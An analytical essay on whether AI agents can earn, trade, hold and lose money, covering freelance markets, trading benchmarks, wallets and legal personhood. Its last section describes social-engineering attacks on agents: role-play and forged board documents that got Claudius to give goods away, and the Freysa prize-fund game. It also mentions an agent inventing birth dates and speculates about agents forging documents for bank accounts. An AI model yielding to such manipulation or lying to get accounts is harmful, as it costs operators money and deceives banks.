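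Some of those companies may have needed less freelance work, so the three cents didn't necessarily buy everything the dollar used to. Either way, the three cents went to the firms that sell the models, and an agent offering its services on Upwork would have received none of it.

The small jobs that agents could most easily do are also becoming scarcer. Upwork said that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less in early 2026, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The median project in the Remote Labor Index, at $200, falls in that range. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) found that postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the index's prices are too low because they didn't adjust them for inflation, but the prices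 may well be too high for work that a client can now do with a chatbot.

Total pay can still rise when prices fall. Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year while average pay per contract fell 13%, which implies that total pay rose by about 65%. Lower prices can attract clients who would never have hired a designer. People with AI tools presumably did most of this work, and an agent would have to compete with them.

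Agents may also undercut one another more readily than people do. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025, *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*) simulated a freelance market in which language models bid for jobs or skipped a round to improve their skills. When the models could see the previous round's winning prices, they kept lowering their bids and spent less time on training.

Bidding low gave little advantage even in the simulation. In the main comparison, GPT-OSS-120B charged an average of 55% of the client's budget on the jobs it won and took in $727, while GPT-5 charged 74% and took in $703 from fewer jobs. The simulated clients chose by a fixed formula, so the experiment is better evidence of how models bid than of what real clients would pay.

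### Where a margin could survive

An agent could keep charging human prices if it had a much better model than anyone else. Fable 5.2's lead on the Remote Labor Index would be worth a lot to a freelancer with exclusive access to the model, but Anthropic sells it to anyone for $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than its predecessor. Only a developer that hasn't yet released its model can count on having a better one than everyone else.

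Reputation looks more promising for ordinary operators. If properly checking a logo or a floor plan takes an hour of the client's time, and the client values that hour at $40, they should be willing to pay up to $40 extra for an agent whose work doesn't need checking. A competitor can buy the same model within hours but would need years to earn a similar record of good reviews.

An agent with that reputation can also take on far more work than a person. In Chiu and colleagues' simulation, the most reputable agents won a disproportionate share of jobs when each agent could do many at once. Inequality was measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets nearly everything. It was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could specialise when there were more types. So a market for agents' work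 could make one agent rich while the typical agent earns very little.

Bigger and messier jobs may also keep their price. Chin and colleagues, at OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related postings had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same line of work and month. AI-related work increasingly includes jobs like connecting a model to a client's software or running a marketing campaign. Huxiu describes a senior marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and charged 20% more per hour.

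Clients pay a consultant partly for knowing their business. After a year with one company, an agent would know things about its customers and files that a rival with the same model wouldn't. It could reasonably charge extra for that knowledge, up to what it would cost the company to explain everything again to a cheaper agent. If the company keeps good records that any agent can read, this premium may be small.

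## Trading and betting with real money

Most of the agents that have tried trading in public have lost money, although trading looks like the most direct way to turn skill into capital. A trader needs no clients, reviews or audience. Anyone with an account can buy and sell at the market price, and a good decision can pay off within minutes.

### Alpha Arena

On 18 October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade for 17 days on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. They traded perpetual futures, which follow the price of a coin and let a trader bet with borrowed money. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), the rules allowed positions of up to 20 times the trader's own stake. At that level, a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out the stake. All six models had the same prompt and market data, and none could read the news.

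Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished first with $12,231 and GPT-5 finished last with $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. DeepSeek made $489, and the other three models lost between 42% and 58%. Together the six turned $60,000 into about $42,300, a loss of 29.5%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives different balances for the four models that lost money, including $3,733 for GPT-5, and its figures imply a combined loss of 28%.

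Trading costs were a large part of the problem. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, over 40% of its trading profit before fees. Gemini made 238 trades to Claude's 38 and paid $1,331 in fees. Nof1 wrote that in early runs the agents took quick, tiny gains that the fees erased. Its founder, Jay Azhang, also said he had made the contest hard on purpose by giving the models only long series of numbers, which language models are bad at reading.

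By 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money in the contest, but Qwen lost about 40% of its balance over the next week. Someone who saw only the 27 October results might have concluded too early that AI could trade.

In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated traders who bought and sold the same coins as the models at random, about as often and with similar leverage. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had done by late October. With six random traders, the chance that at least one does that well is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. The real models weren't independent, because they all traded the same few coins, but a doubled account was still weak evidence of skill.

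Nof1's second round, Season 1.5, ran from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks in four parallel contests, with $10,000 per model in each. One contest had no special rules, one forced the models to limit their losses, one showed them their rivals' standings, and one allowed maximum leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models lost about a third of the combined $320,000 and that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit. A year later, the full second season had not started.

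Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 35% in the contest where it could see its rivals. It placed 158 trades there, while Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt. Qwen had won the first season with just 43 trades, so its infrequent trading in October was apparently not a stable trait.

### Currencies and predictions

A trial at the University of Hong Kong lasted longer and used less volatile markets. Starting in April 2026, ten models with $100,000 each traded currencies, precious metals and an index of US shares for six weeks. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports results ranging from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. The prices were live, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the money was real. Models that traded more or took more risk did no better, and the models that did best on reasoning tests weren't the best traders.

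DeepSeek's model came second in Alpha Arena's first season, but a slightly newer version came last in the Hong Kong ranking. Qwen came first both times, though it would have had a one in ten chance of winning again even if luck alone had decided the Hong Kong ranking.

Prediction markets ought to suit language models better, because the questions are about politics, weather and sport as well as prices. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 of real money each to trade on the exchange Kalshi. After 57 days, all six had lost between 16% and 31%. On another exchange, Polymarket, the same models could choose from every available market and lost 1.1% on average, though they traded there for only half as long.

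A model can forecast well and still earn nothing. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which leading models estimated probabilities about as well as the market but lost money. If the price is 60 cents and the agent also estimates a 60% chance, it has no reason to trade. If it trades anyway, it pays the fees and the gap between the buying and selling prices.

Those contests involved a handful of accounts, but thousands of agents have traded for ordinary users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded 12 memecoins with their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days early that year. A second group traded mostly imaginary money that summer. Neither group was any good at predicting whether prices would rise or fall, and the second lost money.

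### A season of football bets

*KellyBench*, by Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents can build a betting strategy and keep improving it. An agent places simulated bets at real odds on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time. It gets decades of past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, writes its own software to predict the matches, and receives the new results after each matchday. Five models each played the season five times, and the results below assume a starting bankroll of £100,000.

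| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. Information about that season was probably in the models' training data, which should have helped them. Grady and colleagues told the models to bet only by a fixed method and saw no sign that they cheated.

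Bookmakers build a margin into their odds, here about 5.3%. On a bet whose odds imply a 50% chance before the margin is added, a bettor has to win 52.7% of the time to break even. The models' own probabilities were less accurate than the market's, so they would have struggled even without the margin.

Many of them also bet too much. The benchmark takes its name from a formula that John Kelly published in 1956 for the share of a bankroll to stake on a bet:

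*f* = (*r* × *p* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

Here *p* is the chance of winning and *r* is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. Suppose a bet pays even money, so *r* is 1, and has a 60% chance of winning. A cautious agent that estimates the chance at 55% stakes 10% of its money each time, and its bankroll typically grows by about 1.5% per bet. An overconfident agent that estimates the chance at 75% stakes half its money each time, and its bankroll typically shrinks by about 3.3% per bet. After 100 bets, the overconfident agent has typically lost about 97% of its money, even though every bet had a positive expected return.

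Some failures were simpler. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version of the Kelly formula but never managed to use it, and it ended by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. In one of its runs, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the market, so it bet pennies for the rest of the season. GPT-6.2 Astra did something similar in MMM-Bench, and both decisions were probably right.

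People did somewhat better. A person with two years' experience of football models spent a week building one, placed 39 bets and made 5.1%. By that model's own probabilities, the same bets would lose money 38% of the time, so this result isn't proof of skill either. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. Running a model like GPT-5.4 for a season costs about $2,000, so an agent that matched the 5.1% would need a bankroll of about $39,000 just to cover that cost.

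### How long a record has to be

Volatility measures how much returns vary around their average. Suppose a trader's true average gain over the market is *μ* a year, with a volatility of *σ*. After *T* years, the measured average is typically off by about *σ*/√*T*. To be reasonably sure that the gain isn't luck, it should be at least twice that error, which requires

*T* ≥ (2*σ*/*μ*)²

| Average yearly gain over the market | Volatility | Years of trading needed |
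|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 36 |
| 10% | 20% | 16 |
| 10% | 15% | 9 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 15% | 1 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. Bad luck can also hide skill, so a trader with the stated skill passes the test only about half the time after that many years. Raising the chance to 80% takes about twice as long.

A 17-day contest can show skill only if the trader's average yearly gain is more than nine times its volatility. Investors would normally be very happy with a ratio of one. Even a six-week contest would require a ratio of about six. Losing money in such a short trial doesn't prove a lack of skill either, although fees make a loss more likely for frequent traders.

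Backtests avoid the shortage of time by replaying past prices. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) ran six models 91 times through three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and 2026 up to November. The agents saw each headline only after its publication time, and many runs hid the company names so that the models couldn't rely on memorized outcomes.

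Alpha is the return that remains after subtracting what came from the market as a whole and from broad styles, such as growth shares. None of the 91 runs had an alpha clearly different from zero, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The agents' trades did about as well as picking a random share from the same industry on the same day. In 2026 no model had an average return above 8.1%, while an S&P 500 index fund returned 12.1%.

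Wang also shows that a single run is noisy. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. After one year, a run's alpha was uncertain by about 7.2 points, so an agent would need an alpha of over 14% to be distinguishable from chance. An agent with an alpha of 5% would need about eight years of results.

The tested models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are recent but smaller than the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 don't seem to have a public trading record yet, so they might trade much better.

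In *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a trading account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while the S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. But the account traded imaginary money, and instead of the language models' advice it followed fixed fallback rules, which favoured shares that had recently risen. A simple trend-following rule also did well in Wang's test, where it made more money than any of the agents.

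An agent that makes many small, independent bets can show that it has skill much faster. Someone who wins 55% of even-money bets needs about 400 of them to pass the same test, and someone who wins 52% needs about 2,500. A fast trader could place that many in a day. GPT-5.4 averaged 115 bets per season in KellyBench, so at a 55% win rate it would have needed three or four seasons. These counts apply only if the bets are independent, and buying shares in ten technology companies on the same morning is mostly one bet on technology.

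### What limits a trader with skill

Suppose an agent does have an edge and can tell that a share is 0.5% too cheap. Buying it pushes up the price, and a larger order pushes it up more. Wang's backtest includes a common estimate of this cost, which makes the profit on an order of size *Q*

*Q* × (*e* − *v* × √(*Q*/*V*))

where *e* is the edge, *v* is the share's daily volatility and *V* is the value of the shares that change hands on a normal day. With an edge of 0.5%, a volatility of 2% and $100 million of daily trading, and leaving out the cost of selling again, the profits are:

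| Size of the order | Cost of moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.02% | $48 |
| $100,000 | 0.06% | $437 |
| $1 million | 0.20% | $3,000 |
| $2.8 million | 0.33% | $4,600 |
| $6.25 million | 0.50% | $0 |
| $10 million | 0.63% | −$13,200 |

No order in this share can make more than about $4,600, however much money the agent has. An agent that starts with $10,000 is far from this limit, so its early record would not show it. The agent can make more in total by finding the same edge in other shares or on other days, but then it needs more good ideas as well as more money.

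Successful gamblers and funds have run into this limit. Bill Benter used computer models to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, and Grady and colleagues note that he held down his bets because they moved the odds. In pooled betting, the winners share everyone's stakes. If $100,000 of a $1 million pool is on one horse, each dollar bet on it pays back $10 if it wins, ignoring the track's cut. A bettor who knows that the horse has a 12% chance of winning can expect to profit from a small bet. But each extra dollar the bettor stakes lowers the payout on all of them, and at about $22,700 the whole bet only breaks even on average.

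Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, probably the most successful hedge fund ever, closed to new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the remaining outsiders' money. It has kept its size to roughly $10 billion by distributing profits instead of reinvesting them all. Investors would have given it far more, so its managers evidently expected extra money to lower the returns. A fund that earns 40% on $10 billion and pays out all its profit makes $4 billion every year, but that profit stops growing. This limit on profit is very high for Medallion, which has thousands of strategies and decades of research, and it would be much lower for an agent with one good idea about one small market.

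An edge also tends to fade. Traders who find an underpriced share buy it, which raises its price until the bargain is gone. KellyBench's human modeller designed about 260 statistics to predict matches but kept fewer than ten, because several had worked for a few seasons and then stopped. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. He also predicted that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while".

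An agent may also be trading against firms that do nothing else. If news makes a $100 share worth $101, a firm that reacts within milliseconds can buy all the shares on offer at $100 before an agent that checks the market every few minutes has read the headline. Wang tested a rule that bought after good company news and sold after bad. It appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the test let it trade at that day's closing price, even on news released after the close. It lost 0.07% per trade when it had to wait for the next morning's opening price, by which time faster traders had acted on the news.

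Specialised firms also buy data that the public contests didn't provide. Jim Moran tracks 11 such contests on his blog Flat Circle, and the typical model made a profit in only two of them. He told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a top hedge fund, with its research and cheaper trades. If he is right, much of the extra profit would come from the fund's data, and the fund would presumably keep that profit.

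### Better models for everyone

Some of the recorded losses come from mistakes that better models should stop making, such as trading too often, staking too much and forgetting to use their own formulas. In KellyBench, the runs that kept updating their methods lost 11% on average, while those that never did lost 70%. When Grady and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the experts' list of what a good strategy contains, it lost only 0.7% on average over three runs. A newer model may well know what is on that list without being shown it.

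Language models are also getting better at narrower financial tasks. In late 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha. The firm's founder says the models improve with nearly every release. Agents can also follow a trader's rules reliably. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets, it reduced the share it held in stocks in all six pairs of runs. An operator who already has a profitable strategy could therefore use an agent to carry it out.

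An agent that avoids mistakes earns the market's return, less costs. To do better, it has to know something that prices don't yet reflect, which is harder when anyone can rent the same model. Suppose ten agents using the same model all notice that the share in the example is 0.5% too cheap, and each orders $1 million worth. Any one of them would make $3,000 if it ordered alone, but with $10 million ordered in total, each loses about $1,300.

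Copies of a model don't always agree this closely, as the differences between Wang's runs show. But all five models that traded actively, which came from three companies, tended to buy the shares with the best news. Those shares did no better than others over the following week.

An operator with exclusive data, faster connections or a model that nobody else has could still win consistently. An agent without such an advantage can put its money in an index fund. If it had put $10,000 into an S&P 500 fund at the start of 2026, it would have had about $11,200 by mid-November, more than any of Wang's models averaged. Much larger sums could earn the same return, because the market for such a fund is enormous. But earning that return takes no skill, and an agent that started with $10,000 would not catch up with an investor who put $10 million into the same fund.

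## Who holds the money: wallets, bank accounts and legal title

An agent can't buy an index fund by itself because that requires a brokerage account, which brokers open only for people and organisations. In the episodes so far, the operator or someone else has always supplied the account.

When people say that an agent "has" money, they may mean that it can move the money, that it has a contract with the bank holding the money, or that it legally owns the money. Someone can often do one of these without the others. A shop's bookkeeper may know the password to the shop's bank account, but the company is the bank's customer and owns the money. A thief with a stolen crypto key can move coins without any right to them. A child can own savings that only a parent can withdraw.

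Agents have had at most the power to move money, and some haven't had even that. Claudius couldn't pay its own suppliers, and Truth Terminal couldn't sign transactions. Blockworks thought giving Truth Terminal this power would be the "key unlock". In a post that IQ.wiki quotes, the bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, acknowledged "a strong pull" towards letting it transact but called this the least interesting part of the project.

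### Who can take the money back

In the simplest arrangement, the operator keeps the only key and makes every payment. The agent can ask for money but can't take any.

If the operator gives the agent a copy of the key, either of them can empty the wallet. The agent could also create a new key and move the coins to an address that the operator has never used. Creating a key takes very little skill because a key is a large random number. But most agents store their files on the operator's computer, so the operator could probably find the new key there. CryptoRank claims that humans control the wallets of all AI agents. This fits Truth Terminal but is too strong as a technical claim.

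Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments, introduced wallet access for agents in November 2026. Agents with this access can receive, transfer and spend funds, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base*. Being able to move money doesn't make an agent its owner. Users of Binance Wallet's version can set spending limits and approve the addresses an agent may pay, according to the same article. Most operators who let an agent spend money would be wise to set a limit.

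If an agent has a $200 daily limit and its owner checks the wallet once a week, it can waste at most $1,400 between checks. At that limit, it would need almost 14 years to spend $1 million. The owner can raise the limit as the agent proves reliable, so the owner decides how much capital the agent controls.

A bank card works similarly, except that the bank can also block it. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs trials and MMM-Bench had bank accounts, but these gave them little independence. A fault at the bank stopped Saul, the agent promoting the GutCheck app, from using its card. Bottleneck Labs could also cancel the invoices that two other agents had sent.

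Sealed hardware gives an operator much less control. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner can't normally read. A program running there can create a wallet key and never reveal it. The chip can also sign a statement that identifies the program, so outsiders can check that it has no hidden instruction to send the coins to the operator.

The operator can still switch off the computer. The coins are then lost unless someone has a backup of the key, and anyone who has a backup can take them. An operator who can update the program can also install a version that hands over the coins, but if nobody can update it, its mistakes can never be fixed.

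Finally, a company, foundation or trust can own the money and let an agent manage some of it. Its directors or trustees can withdraw the agent's access, and a court can order them to pay a debt.

| Arrangement | What the agent can spend alone | Who can take or block the money |
|---|---|---|
| The operator keeps the only key | Nothing | The operator |
| The operator and the agent both have the key | Everything | Whichever of them acts first |
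| A card or wallet with a spending limit | Up to the limit | The owner, and usually the bank or card company |
| A key in sealed hardware, with no backup and no updates | Whatever the program allows | Nobody can easily take it, but the operator can switch off the machine |
| A company or foundation owns the money | Whatever the directors allow | The directors, or a court |

Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the coins at any address, even if the key is in sealed hardware. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this, although an exchange can refuse to convert suspicious bitcoin into dollars.

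### What became of Truth Terminal's wallet

In October 2024, Ayrey wrote that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet and would transfer it to a "legal entity (trust or similar)". According to IQ.wiki, he also promised not to change its holdings until "a transparent governance process" was in place.

By late January 2025 he had set up a foundation to manage the bot's wallet and intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that he saw this as a short-term solution and eventually wanted to make the bot an autonomous entity.

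Ayrey and a finance committee agreed to the private Fartcoin sale that month, which shows that they made the decisions. Ayrey still described a lasting council as future work, so it is debatable whether the sale followed the transparent process he had promised. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* attributes the sale to the founder, which seems fair.

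It isn't clear that the foundation ever became the wallet's legal owner. In October 2025, Walker wrote that the Truth Collective, which Ayrey had set up early that year, "will be" a non-profit that owns the wallets until AIs are allowed to own property. The Truth Collective is presumably the foundation Ayrey announced in January. If so, the future tense suggests the transfer was still unfinished nine months later.

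The blockchain can't show who legally owns the bot's coins, because it records only movements between addresses. Hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account in October 2024, and he says the bot's coins, which the hackers hadn't reached, were then moved to a more secure wallet. That may have changed who could move them, but it didn't by itself change who owned them.

It is also unclear who owned the coins in the first place. Strangers sent them to an address they associated with a bot, but a bot can't own anything. The most natural answer is that they were gifts to Ayrey, though a court might decide that he held them for some purpose the donors had in mind. Walker reports that the holdings passed $66 million on paper at their peak, so the answer could matter a great deal for tax.

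Moving the coins to a non-profit would limit what Ayrey could take from them, because founders of non-profits generally can't pay themselves the profits, although they can draw a salary. It wouldn't give the bot any rights. If the people in charge spent all the money on themselves, a regulator might object, but the bot couldn't sue them. Truth Terminal's website lists "invest in stocks and real estate" among the bot's goals. A foundation could do both for the bot, but the foundation would own the shares and the buildings.

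### What banks and company law require

An agent would need legal personhood to own property. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, defines legal personhood as the recognised ability to have rights and obligations. The rights include owning property, opening a bank account and suing. The obligations include paying taxes and honouring contracts. Brakel distinguishes the "thick" personhood of human citizens from the "thin" personhood of companies and some rivers. Thin personhood would be enough for an agent to keep money, but current law treats AI systems as tools and gives them neither kind.

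Banks also have to identify their customers, mainly to prevent money laundering. An American bank must collect a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account for them. Under a rule that took effect in 2018, a bank opening an account for a company must identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it, plus at least one person who controls it. Crypto exchanges that pay out dollars have to identify their customers too.

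Company law often requires a human as well. A British company, for example, must have at least one human director. American law is more flexible, which is why the best-known proposal for giving software a company comes from the United States.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued for over a decade that software can already do most of what a legal person can. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and can arrange nearly everything by private agreement. It goes roughly like this:

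1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person leaves, and the LLC continues without any members.

The LLC is still a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and sue. The program isn't one, but it decides what the LLC does. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) calls the result basic legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate of it". Häusermann explains in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a reply from the perspective of Swiss law, that the LLC can even own the program that controls it.

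Bayern maintains that this needs no new law. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he adds that regulators would find it very hard to prevent such companies, because founders can choose among many jurisdictions and legal structures. Software might also get away with ignoring the law. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Organizations* that nobody in the United States checks birth certificates when recording property deeds.

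Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts that the method works and finds this alarming. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* argues that legal entities without human controllers would greatly increase the threat from AI.

Other critics doubt that courts would allow it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects three of their reasons: that the idea is too far outside legal experience, that judges will fear a robot takeover, and that the law exists to promote human rights. But his argument rests on the wording of the statutes, and a judge in a real case might still find a way to stop such a company. The risk is probably greatest when the last member leaves, because some statutes dissolve an LLC that goes too long without members. A court would then have to decide whether the founder's agreement can override that rule.

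A bank could stop the plan before any judge saw it. A memberless LLC has no owners to identify, but the bank must still name a person who controls the company, and it won't open an account if nobody volunteers. If the founder volunteers, the bank can hold them responsible, and they may be able to give it instructions about the money.

Bitcoin avoids this problem and was central to the original argument. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, wrote that bitcoin allowed software to do business on its own behalf without using the traditional financial system. A memberless LLC whose program had the only key to a bitcoin wallet would come closest to an agent that owns its money. None of the agents in these episodes seems to have had such a company.

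### Argentina's bill

The most ambitious attempt to change the law was a companies bill that President Javier Milei's government sent to Argentina's Congress on 29 May 2026. According to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, the bill would let a company do all its business through AI agents, with no employees, as long as its name included the word "Automated".

A company with no owners is more radical than one with no employees, since many companies that only hold investments have no employees. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that the bill made human shareholders optional for a "non-human corporation", which could hold assets and sign contracts itself. Yet even the bill's most autonomous type of company needed a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter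 with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) describes this as a reversal by the government, and El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that it rules out companies with no human participation. The responsible party may itself be a company, so a founder could put several companies between an agent and the nearest human. But that doesn't help the agent much if each of those companies also needs someone responsible for it.

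The change didn't satisfy everyone. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reports that the plan was still a bill at the end of September, and that experts who spoke to the news agency EFE called it a leap into the void that would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity". A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and has rules for identifying a company's real owners.

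The critics worry mainly that nobody would pay for damage an AI entity causes. Brakel argues that a firm could set up such an entity, have it take risks the firm wouldn't take itself, and let it fail when things go wrong. Companies already use subsidiaries this way, but subsidiaries have human directors, whom a court can sometimes punish. It is unclear what would deter a program, or which copy of it a court should fine.

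In the United States, by contrast, lawmakers have mostly opposed legal personhood for AI. Idaho and Utah had banned it by 2024, and Brakel reports that legislators in several states have moved to do the same. He also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters wanted AI always to be a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but another organisation ran the poll.

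These bans may not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person is the LLC rather than the software. Such companies also became slightly easier to hide in March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a federal register, although banks still had to make their own checks.

### What a more capable agent could change

A better model would still have no date of birth to give a bank, so it would have to lie, as Gemini 4 Neon did when it invented birth dates for sign-up forms in MMM-Bench. Greater ability could make such lies more convincing, so fraud is one way it could loosen this limit. The hackers who took over Ayrey's X account used fake documents to deceive the company that managed his website's domain, and a capable agent could probably forge similar ones. But an account opened by fraud is a bad place to keep a large sum, because the bank can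 freeze it as soon as anyone notices, and banks tend to examine large balances more closely.

An agent could instead pay someone to own the account on its behalf. It would then have to worry about that person taking the money. Suppose the owner gets $2,000 a year and discounts future income at 10% a year. The fees, continued for ever, are worth $20,000 today, so someone who cared only about money would empty the account once it held more than that. In general, the yearly fee has to satisfy

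*w* ≥ *r* × *B*

where *w* is the fee, *r* the owner's discount rate and *B* the balance. Protecting $1 million this way would cost $100,000 a year. Dividing it among 50 people wouldn't help, because 50 fees of $2,000 also come to $100,000. If the agent invested the money at 10%, the fees would take the whole return.

People pay their representatives much less than this because they can sue a thief or go to the police. An agent can't sue, so lacking legal personhood costs it more as its balance grows. A wallet that needs two of three people to sign would reduce the cost, since one dishonest person couldn't empty it. Bayern's LLC might also reduce it, because the company could sue if it found a lawyer willing to take instructions from a program.

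These difficulties matter only if the agent is trying to keep money for itself. A company can legally own a billion dollars today and let an agent trade with it. None of the experiments in business or trading failed because the agent lacked legal title. The lack of title affects *k*, the share an agent keeps, much more than it affects what the agent can earn.

A more reliable agent would probably also get more freedom from its operator. An owner who has checked an agent's payments for two years without finding a mistake may stop checking and raise its spending limit. The agent could then control a large sum in practice, but the owner could take it back the first time they disagreed.

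## Theft, manipulation and dishonest income

An agent can lose its money to strangers as well as to its operator. Many agents read messages from anyone, and someone who can persuade an agent to pay doesn't need the key to its wallet. Since 2024, people have persuaded agents to give away snacks, a games console and a prize fund worth about $47,000. Agents have also taken money themselves, though mostly in simulations.

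### A newsroom against a vending machine

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try to outwit Claudius, the agent from its office snack shop. The newsroom's machine had no lock, so anyone could have stolen a drink, but the journalists chose to argue with Claudius instead. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished.

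The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was strict while only a handful of people could message it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. After more than 140 messages, the reporter Katherine Long convinced Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. A colleague then told it to stop charging, citing an invented company rule, and it set every price to zero. Around the same time, it bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red, although the staff returned the PlayStation.

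After a week, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took over, with Seymour Cash as chief executive. The pair refused all special requests for a while. Long then produced forged documents in which the shop's board suspended Cash's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Cash discussed this with Claudius and gave in, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the long conversations might have filled Claudius's context window, so that it lost track of its goals. Anthropic also said this model had fewer guardrails than the Claude it sells to the public. In its own account, Anthropic blames many such problems on training models to be helpful, which leads them to treat customers as a friend would. A developer could train a shopkeeping model to be less obliging, so this weakness may well shrink. But Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and the test can't show how often the newest models would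 give in to equally determined people.

Long spent hours on her first success, just to get some free snacks. Nobody would do that for a living, but an agent with a million dollars would attract people who try to take its money full-time.

### Paying to attack Freysa

Freysa, a public game that opened on 22 November 2024, offered players real money for the same kind of persuasion. An AI agent controlled a prize fund and was instructed never to release it. Anyone could pay a fee to send the agent a message, and 70% of the fee went into the fund if the message failed, according to Bitcoinist.

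Willison (2024) reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that 195 people sent the Freysa agent 482 messages, and that a message cost $444.36 by the time somebody won. The winner got the agent to confuse paying money out with taking it in. Willison puts the prize at around $45,000, and The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) puts it at about $47,000.

If the fund came entirely from fees, the players paid about $67,000 to win that $47,000, so they lost money as a group, although the winner presumably made a large profit. Freysa's instructions and source code were public, which gave careful players an advantage that a thief wouldn't always have.

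### Losses without any persuasion

On 18 March 2025 a thief took 55.5 ETH, worth about $104,000, from aixbt, an agent that comments on crypto markets. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* quotes the agent's maintainer as saying the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The thief had got into the agent's control dashboard. A more sceptical model might not have helped, because it would still have had to obey instructions from its own dashboard. According to *AiXBT token slides 6% after AI influencer suffers hack* (Poddar, 2025), the team reported the thief's wallet and moved to new servers.

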